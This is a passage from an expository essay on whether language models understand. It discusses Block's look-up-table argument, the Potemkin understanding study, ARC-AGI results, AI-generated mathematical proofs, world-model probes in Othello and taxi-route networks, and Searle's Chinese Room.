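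A machine would need less storage if it kept a branching tree instead of whole conversations. It needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the tree branches only at the interrogator's turns. For the first question, the machine must store 10¹⁵ replies. Any of 10¹⁵ second questions could follow each reply, so the second turn needs 10³⁰ replies, and so on.

| Interrogator's turns | Replies the machine must store |
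|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | about 10³⁰ |
| 3 | about 10⁴⁵ |
| 4 | about 10⁶⁰ |
| 50 (one hour) | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

If a reply takes up 100 bytes, the table for a single question would fill 100,000 one-terabyte drives, which is expensive but possible. At Block's pace, Turing's five-minute test allows about four questions. A table for four questions would use up all the atoms in roughly a thousand stars like the Sun, even if each reply could fit on one atom. A machine that must handle anything the interrogator types would need a still larger table, because people can also type nonsense and sentences of other lengths.

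### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

One response to Block is that we can learn nothing about real machines from one that nobody could build. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has developed this response furthest. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he tried to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopelessly flawed with the strong sense that a pass would mean something. He concedes that passing can't *logically* prove intelligence, but argues that it can prove it statistically, given how much information a physical object can hold. In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), he calculated the longest test that a memorising machine could support, which depends on the radius of its storage and on how densely information can be packed in space and time. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives this limit as no more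 than a few seconds.

Block anticipated this objection, and his main reply is that his machine only has to be conceivable. The behavioural view is supposed to define intelligence, and a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could satisfy it. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head, but this reply is less convincing and his argument doesn't need it.

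Shieber and Block can both be right because they answer different questions. Dr Benchmark, the scientist who thinks that good performance constitutes understanding, has to account for every conceivable machine, including Block's. Someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding has to account only for machines that could exist. Shieber's limit strongly helps this second position, because a machine that fits in a building and gets through an hour's questioning must be able to produce vastly more replies than it stores. It must therefore generate them in some more compact way, which in Wilkenfeld's terms means that it compresses.

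This still doesn't show that the economical method amounts to understanding. Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. People who set out to probe the program were rarely fooled for long. So a long conversation is good evidence that a system isn't looking up its answers in a table, but only good answers to hard and varied questions are evidence that it isn't relying on simple tricks like matching key words.

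Supporters of the ability account could also put the size limit into their definition. Daniel Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block calls this a surrender, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. He is right that a strict behaviourist can't accept it, but it seems a minor concession for anyone else. An examiner who bans notes also restricts how students arrive at their answers, and doesn't need a theory of the student's brain to do so.

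Block's other reply to Dennett is harder to answer. He imagines a computer that tracks every elementary particle in your body and calculates what your fingers would type. It can go on for a decade by solving the same equations repeatedly, so it avoids the exponential growth. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it only calculates trajectories. Many people will say that a perfect simulation of a thinker does think, much as they disagree about John Searle's Chinese Room, where a person answers in Chinese by following a rule book. Block concedes that he has only sketched this part of his case.

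### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Unlike Block's machine, real language models make some mistakes that a person with the same knowledge would be unlikely to make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses such mistakes to question whether exams meant for people are valid for machines at all.

An exam covers a tiny fraction of what an examiner could ask about a concept. One argument for why exams still work is that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

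Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. A "keystone" is a smallest set of test items with this property: if an interpretation a *human* might hold agrees with *f*\* on those items, it agrees everywhere. If machines can hold interpretations that no human would, a machine can get every keystone item right and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were supposedly all façade.

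"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. It then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words did not rhyme.

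The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They classified about 28% of examples wrongly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing.

A second experiment tested whether the models agreed with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and judged in a separate conversation whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. However, o3-mini did much worse in a third experiment, where models wrote new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them and graded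 the answers. Its grades differed from what they should have been about a third of the time.

### What is wrong with the Potemkin study

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The study assumes that people who can define a haiku understand haikus, but the student who recites a memorised logic proof shows that this can be wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and adds that people can give good examples of things they can't define. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring machines against an idealised human, "anthropofabulation".

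Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that, they say, no human who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and this improved the models' results only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who gets 90% of independent questions right will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time, so many people who understand a concept might fail that test.

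The LessWrong post also criticises the data for psychological biases, which came from 40 responses on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists, hired online, labelled the responses. Competent people could easily disagree about whether a stranger's story shows the sunk cost fallacy. The post also argues that the scaling inflates the failure rates, and halves all of them to correct for it. That goes too far, because the scaling applied to classification but not to producing or editing examples, so the 40% figures should not be halved. The post accepts that even its lower failure rates are some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

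The models in the study are also old. Newer research still finds gaps between knowing and applying, though they vary a lot. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of stories a Llama model recognised what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted or judged the character's behaviour only 27.5% of the time. On another set of stories the gaps almost vanished, and on a third one model did better at the harder kind of question. Part of the gap also closed with different prompts, so at least that part is better described as an unused ability than a missing one.

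Some newer failures look quite unlike a façade. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed an essential phrase from the definition of a technical term and asked models whether the definition was correct. In one case, GPT-5.2 put the missing phrase back in its own reasoning and then approved the incomplete definition. Models that didn't reason first took the definition more literally and noticed the omission. GPT-5.2 apparently missed the error because it knew the concept well enough to fill in the phrase, and the researchers think people would also find such omissions hard to spot.

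None of this supports the conclusion that language models understand nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a particular failure can show a total lack of some mental capacity only if that capacity is all or nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) looks at potemkins alongside other odd failures and concludes that models' understanding is real but uneven. That seems about right for the models these studies tested.

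The Potemkin study gives little reason to reject the ability account, because it used a behavioural test to show that the models couldn't apply concepts. It does give reason not to test one ability and assume the rest. People who have one of Alison Hills's six abilities, such as explaining a reason in their own words or applying it to a similar case, tend to have the others. These models had some without others, so an examiner has to test each one.

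### Tests that were supposed to require understanding

Researchers have often tried to find a single task that a machine could do only if it understood, such as the Winograd schema challenge. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* gives the example of a tree that crashes through a roof, after which the owner has to "get it removed" or "get it repaired". Knowing that "it" means the tree in the first case and the roof in the second seems to take common sense. But researchers found that the wording of such sentences contained statistical clues, so a model could choose correctly without knowing anything about trees or roofs.

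The ARC-AGI tests are designed to rule out shortcuts by making every puzzle new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. In May 2025 François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

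Models' scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored below 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software.

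These results show that language models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so claims in early 2026 that they could not were true only of the models of that time. A look-up table is also a poor explanation of the scores, since a player can't look up the rules of a game that is new to it. Anyone who cited the old scores as evidence that models don't understand should accept the new ones as evidence that they do, at least for puzzles of this kind.

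Critics can justifiably say that a test a machine has passed didn't require understanding if they can point to a shortcut, as researchers could with Winograd schemas. If they say this without identifying a shortcut, their claim that the machine lacks understanding becomes impossible to test.

The scores don't show how far the ability extends. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI companies compete on these tests, and a company can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles without ever showing it the real ones. A high score may then reflect skill at small abstract games more than a general ability to work out unfamiliar situations. To find out, researchers would have to test the models on unfamiliar situations that don't look like ARC puzzles.

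### Solving a problem and explaining it

The view that models only retrieve what others have written is hardest to defend in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its models of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. The company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The same month OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Block's programmers could not have stored these proofs, because nobody knew them.

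In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

This claim makes at least as much sense if it is about what people understand rather than what the machines understand. For most of history, a person who solved a famous problem almost always understood it better than anyone else, so a proof was good evidence of its author's understanding. Publishing the proof usually taught others something too. A machine's proof can settle the question without showing that any person understands the problem or helping anyone to understand it.

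The connection has weakened even for papers with human authors. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. They disclosed this, and simplifying a proof takes some understanding of it. But other authors might submit a correct proof they can't follow.

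STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but one of them must explain each paper in a video, and nobody may submit more than five papers. The conference needs a way to choose among submissions because its public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings.

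For human authors, asking for an explanation is a sensible change. A person can now get a proof from a machine, but to explain it clearly they must usually work out how the steps fit together. Authors may also discover gaps in their understanding, as people did when they tried to explain a zipper. A recorded video is still a weak test, because an author can read out a script written by an AI. Viewers also can't ask follow-up questions the way Turing's examiner could. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) discusses a proposal that comes closer to an oral exam. A group of theoretical computer scientists urges hiring committees to look at only a few of each candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them.

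For a language model, explaining is probably the weaker of the two tests. Models train on enormous numbers of explanations, and in the Potemkin study they were much better at stating definitions than at using them. A fluent account of a well-known theorem might draw heavily on textbooks in the training data, but those textbooks can't supply a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved.

Solving also has a weakness as a test, because a single proof is little evidence that the solver can handle nearby problems. Someone who has proved a theorem might be unable to say which assumptions the proof needs, and a machine might have found the proof by a long search that taught it nothing else. An examiner can test for this with a version of Woodward's question about what would happen if things had been different. The examiner removes one assumption from the theorem, then asks which step of the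 proof breaks and whether the theorem is still true. If the theorem is no longer true, the examiner asks for a counterexample. These questions combine explaining with solving, and mathematicians can check the answers. They are also as hard to prepare for as the question about a winter's day, because the examiner can choose the assumption after hearing the explanation.

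## Judging understanding by a system's internal model

An examiner can ask a machine only some of the possible questions, so any verdict on its understanding includes a guess about how it would have answered the rest. On the internal-model account, understanding means having the right representation or algorithm inside. An examiner who finds one has a reason to expect the machine to succeed on untested cases.

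EQUATION, the imaginary program that calculates how far things fall, is an example of what this adds. Someone who has read its formula knows that it will return about 261 metres for 7.3 seconds, while someone who has seen only its answers for one, two and three seconds has to guess. The person who has read the formula also knows that this answer will be badly wrong for a feather, because the formula leaves out the air. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason why researchers who mainly care about abilities still look inside.

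Researchers look for a world model in a neural network because nobody can read a formula off its weights. Chen and colleagues use Yildirim and Paul's definition, which requires a world model to preserve the structure of some part of the world and to affect behaviour. For example, a street map preserves structure if streets that meet on the map also meet in the city, and it affects behaviour if changing the map changes a driver's route.

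### Reading a game board from activations

The best-known search for a world model used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

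Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on such lists. Each move, such as E3 or C5, was one word in a vocabulary of 60. They did not give the model the rules or any information about a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

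The researchers then trained a probe, a second, much smaller network that predicts some fact from the first network's activations. Their probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time, and the best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. A probe of an untrained network is a fairer comparison, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. That probe was wrong about 25% of the time.

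A probe can show that information about the board is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation and altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This second result is especially good evidence of a world model, because the training games contained no examples of what to play on such boards.

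*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats Li's comparison with a crow. The crow sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. After many games, it starts to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. After this, it would be hard to argue that the crow was only repeating sounds.

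### What later work did to the Othello result

The successful probes in the original experiment were themselves small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, were wrong more than 20% of the time. The need for more complex probes was one reason to doubt that the network really represented the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a simple probe for black discs tested for the wrong property. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

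This also made the intervention simpler. If *x* is the list of activations and *p* is the pattern for "mine", changing a disc to "mine" means replacing *x* with *x* + α*p*, where α sets the strength of the change. The researchers did this at every layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven models learned the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%, and that the models learned very similar features.

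But Nanda and colleagues found that the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network can't have computed those moves from the complete board. A shortcut may be enough at that stage, because each empty square is more likely to be a legal move when fewer are left. Changing the internal board in the second half of games still changed the predicted moves as expected, so it had some influence.

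### A map with impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argued that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

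Two stricter tests compare what the model allows after different histories. The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same situation and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different situations and checks whether the model can identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

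The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network had to predict the next direction. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random wandering. All three predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The first also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

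The network did much worse on the stricter tests. The researchers also tested it with detours, sometimes replacing its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Compression (perfect = 1) | Distinction (perfect = 1) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

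The network trained on random routes did best, but when 75% of turns were detours, only about half of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from its routes, starting with the real intersections and adding a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real streets. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether random errors alone could explain this, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

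They applied the same tests to the Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, which supports the original result. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 112,000 games between experts, and it scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games were valid, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. This is probably because experts and efficient drivers avoid most possible situations, so a network that learns from them rarely encounters unusual ones.

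### An accurate map and a weak sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the network trained on random taxi routes, the same one that had seemed to have the impossible map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. They could also tell which intersection would come next for 89.2% of legal moves.

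The researchers then checked whether the network used this map. They put the taxi one move from its destination and changed the network's activations to represent another intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the activation patterns of random intersections instead.

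Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations, so the network needs more than a map to navigate.

They trace the impossible streets to errors about the taxi's position. The network represents over 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers per layer, so the patterns for different intersections have to overlap, and activating one partly activates others. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then predict a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions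 in ordinary routes and 5.4% in the test.

The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The explanation may also show why the earlier check for careless errors was misleading. Vafa and colleagues had inserted errors at random, but a network that confuses two intersections makes errors that fit the wrong intersection.

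So the impossible map is no longer good evidence that this network lacked an accurate one. The network's failures were real, though, and the intervention fixed only some of them. The 2026 results also don't show that the networks trained on shortest routes had accurate maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one of these networks and 17.1% in the other. Both had a working goal compass, so they were like drivers who know which way to head but have a poor street map.

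### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict would also learn something like Newton's law.

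Researchers simulated many solar systems and trained a transformer on the positions of each sun and its planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had already learned Newtonian mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for formulas that matched these predictions, the formulas did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

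This is an example of what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. For Othello, the researchers can label each possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled games and ask it to label others. After many rounds with different labels, they calculate two scores:

- how often the network gives the same label to two games that have reached the same board;
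- how often it gives different labels to two games that have reached different boards.

A network that always outputs 1 gets a perfect first score and a second score of zero. The Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned more about legal moves than about the boards.

Beckmann and colleagues offer a different interpretation based on the taxi network, which also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns but can still distinguish them. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, so the grouping limits the damage from errors. A network can therefore group situations by their legal moves and still have a detailed world model.

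The orbit simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's description was enough to predict it. Nothing in the original training required the network to represent forces. The researchers wanted to find out whether accurate prediction automatically produces Newton's law, and the experiment is good evidence that it doesn't. It doesn't show that the network lacked a good model of orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with training sets as large as 20 billion pieces of data, and that the reason remained unclear.

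### Three tiers of understanding

The Othello and taxi networks each deal with one narrow domain. Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to apply the internal-model account to large language models, which deal with almost everything people write about. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it by what a system connects.

| Tier | What the system connects | Mechanism | Example |
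|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, or a representation that changes with events | The link from the bridge to San Francisco, or the Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out the rule | Modular addition, or "clock arithmetic", in a small network |

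The bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The link to San Francisco depends on weights through which the bridge feature activates a feature for the city.

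Beckmann and Queloz set a higher standard for the third tier, principled understanding. Many language models have a circuit that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears later, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Jordan" next. It works for any sequence, even a random one, but they don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. They do count the modular addition circuit, because it replaces a table of memorised sums with a method that works for every sum.

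They also distinguish between using a principle learned in training and discovering a new one while solving a problem. They thought language models were weak at discovering new principles, largely because the models did poorly on ARC puzzles. Models scored much higher in late 2026, so that judgement is out of date, at least for this kind of puzzle.

Their other main conclusion is that language models run many different mechanisms at once, which they call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the answer at roughly 92 and others to work out its final digits. Together they give 95. The Othello network also contains narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full.

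A correct mechanism doesn't always determine a model's output. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on a model with a circuit that correctly handled the structure of logical arguments. Other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible, and sometimes outweighed that circuit. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that contained a claim such as "all vegetations are institutions".

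### A correct representation that goes unused

One objection to the internal-model account is that a system could have a correct representation and never use it, like the person who misapplies the law of gravitation encoded in their brain. Supporters can reply that an unused representation isn't a world model, because a world model has to affect behaviour. The interventions on the Othello and taxi networks therefore matter much more than the probes.

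Chen and colleagues ask whether this requirement reintroduces the ability account. It does to some extent, but the two accounts remain different. The internal-model account requires the representation to influence what the system does, but doesn't require the system to do everything well. Taxi networks with similarly accurate maps, for example, can perform differently. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large network with a smaller one, also trained on random routes, whose map was about as accurate. The smaller one completed 96.7% of routes without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the larger one. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking less about whether a system *has* a world model and more about how well it represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses what to do.

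Sceptics could still say that a representation that affects behaviour isn't enough for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model. Someone could find jet streams in its numbers, but few people would say that it understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello board is easy to read from the activations, that its representation seems to mirror the layout of the squares, and that changing it changes the moves. But changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast, so the last point doesn't distinguish the two cases. A simpler reply is to accept the comparison. Dr Decode credits EQUATION with some understanding of falling objects, and could consistently credit a good climate model with some understanding of the atmosphere.

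### A patchwork that works almost everywhere

The other objection concerns a system that has no unified model, only a large collection of rules of thumb that together almost always give the right answer. The internal-model account seems to imply that this system understands very little, which is hard to accept if people can rely on it. On the ability account, it understands nearly everything it deals with.

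The taxi network trained on shortest routes did very well on ordinary routes, but when detours replaced just 1% of its turns, only 66% of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4, although it solved all of their seating puzzles. When two sets of clues left exactly the same seating plans possible, GPT-4 often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. GPT-4 is an old model, but the example shows that correct answers can hide an inconsistent method. A patchwork of rules tends to fail in cases the rules don't cover, and tests of ordinary cases can easily miss those failures.

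This answer doesn't work for a patchwork with no gaps. Supporters of the internal-model account would have to say that something is missing even though no test could reveal it, as Dr Decode does about a look-up table that contains every answer. They can make this easier to accept by treating understanding as a matter of degree. In Wilkenfeld's terms, a system understands more if it can produce more from less, so a few hundred general rules would show more understanding than a billion narrow ones.

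Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on rules of thumb, but they think the difference is that people can override these rules and try to replace them with a few general principles. This may be true of scientists, but it seems a demanding standard for ordinary understanding, since many good cooks have never looked for the principles behind their recipes.

A more practical problem is that the mixture of mechanisms weakens the main reason for looking inside a system. Finding a correct circuit justifies expecting success on an untested case only if that circuit determines the answer there. The circuit for logical structure may determine the answer when an argument is about apples and fruit, but be overridden by other mechanisms when the argument is about vegetations and institutions. Researchers who find a correct circuit therefore also have to intervene on it across many kinds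 of input to establish where it determines the answer.

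## Whether understanding requires contact with the world or conscious experience

Supporters of the ability account and the internal-model account disagree about what understanding is, but both can allow that a computer might understand just by running the right program. Some philosophers argue that a machine could give good answers, and even have an accurate internal model, and still understand nothing. One reason they give is that the machine has had no contact with the things its answers are about. Another is that it has no conscious experience.

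### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument of this kind is the Chinese Room. *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), introduced it in response to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story says that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, people conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. The program could draw similar conclusions because it stored general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers held that it literally understood the stories.

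Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify each Chinese symbol only by its shape and specify which symbols he should return for the ones he receives. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese.

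Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program by hand and answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker.
2. That person would not understand Chinese.
3. If the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. The result would be the same for any other program.
5. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person in the room lacks.
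6. Therefore no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program.

### Whether the whole room understands

People who give the "systems reply" reject premise 3. They agree that Searle understands no Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. They think the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

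This answer is weaker than it looks, because a process inside a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives Jack Copeland's example of people catching cricket balls while parts of their brains solve equations that they could not solve themselves. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a separate mind, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against its existence.

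Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this extra understanding is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. He is right, so the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands. But premise 3 also needs support, and Searle offers little besides the intuition that the idea is absurd. Intuition is a poor guide here because it is hard to picture what the person would be doing. If a language model needs 100 billion multiplications to produce one word, a person doing one multiplication per second by hand would take more than 3,000 years to produce it.

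### Water pipes and cameras

The "brain simulator reply" is an objection to premise 4. Suppose the program simulates the firing of every nerve cell in a native Chinese speaker's brain. Its proponents say that if the machine understands nothing, we would also have to deny that the native speaker understands Chinese.

Searle replaces the room with a system of water pipes, in which each junction corresponds to a connection between nerve cells. A man opens and closes valves according to the program, and answers in Chinese come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the brain's pattern of firing but not its causal power to produce understanding. He doesn't say which physical properties give the brain this power. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial brain made of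 other materials might think too. He compares this to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll, a question only research could settle.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a version, proposed by Paul and Patricia Churchland, that is closer to today's neural networks. Many people work in parallel, each doing a small part of the computation, so nobody should expect any one of them to understand the conversation. Searle pictured a gym full of people who speak only English and said they obviously didn't understand Chinese, either individually or together. Most people would agree about the individuals, but the earlier disagreement remains over whether the whole group could understand.

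Supporters of the "robot reply" reject premise 5. They would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see a hamburger and pick it up. Searle points out that they are conceding that running a program is not enough by itself. He is right, but someone who thinks a machine needs contact with the world can accept that. Searle also imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. His argument again depends on premise 3, because the supporters claim that the robot would understand, and Searle describes only the person inside it.

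### An octopus that has never seen a coconut

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words come to be about things, and not just about other words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols the learner can't read.

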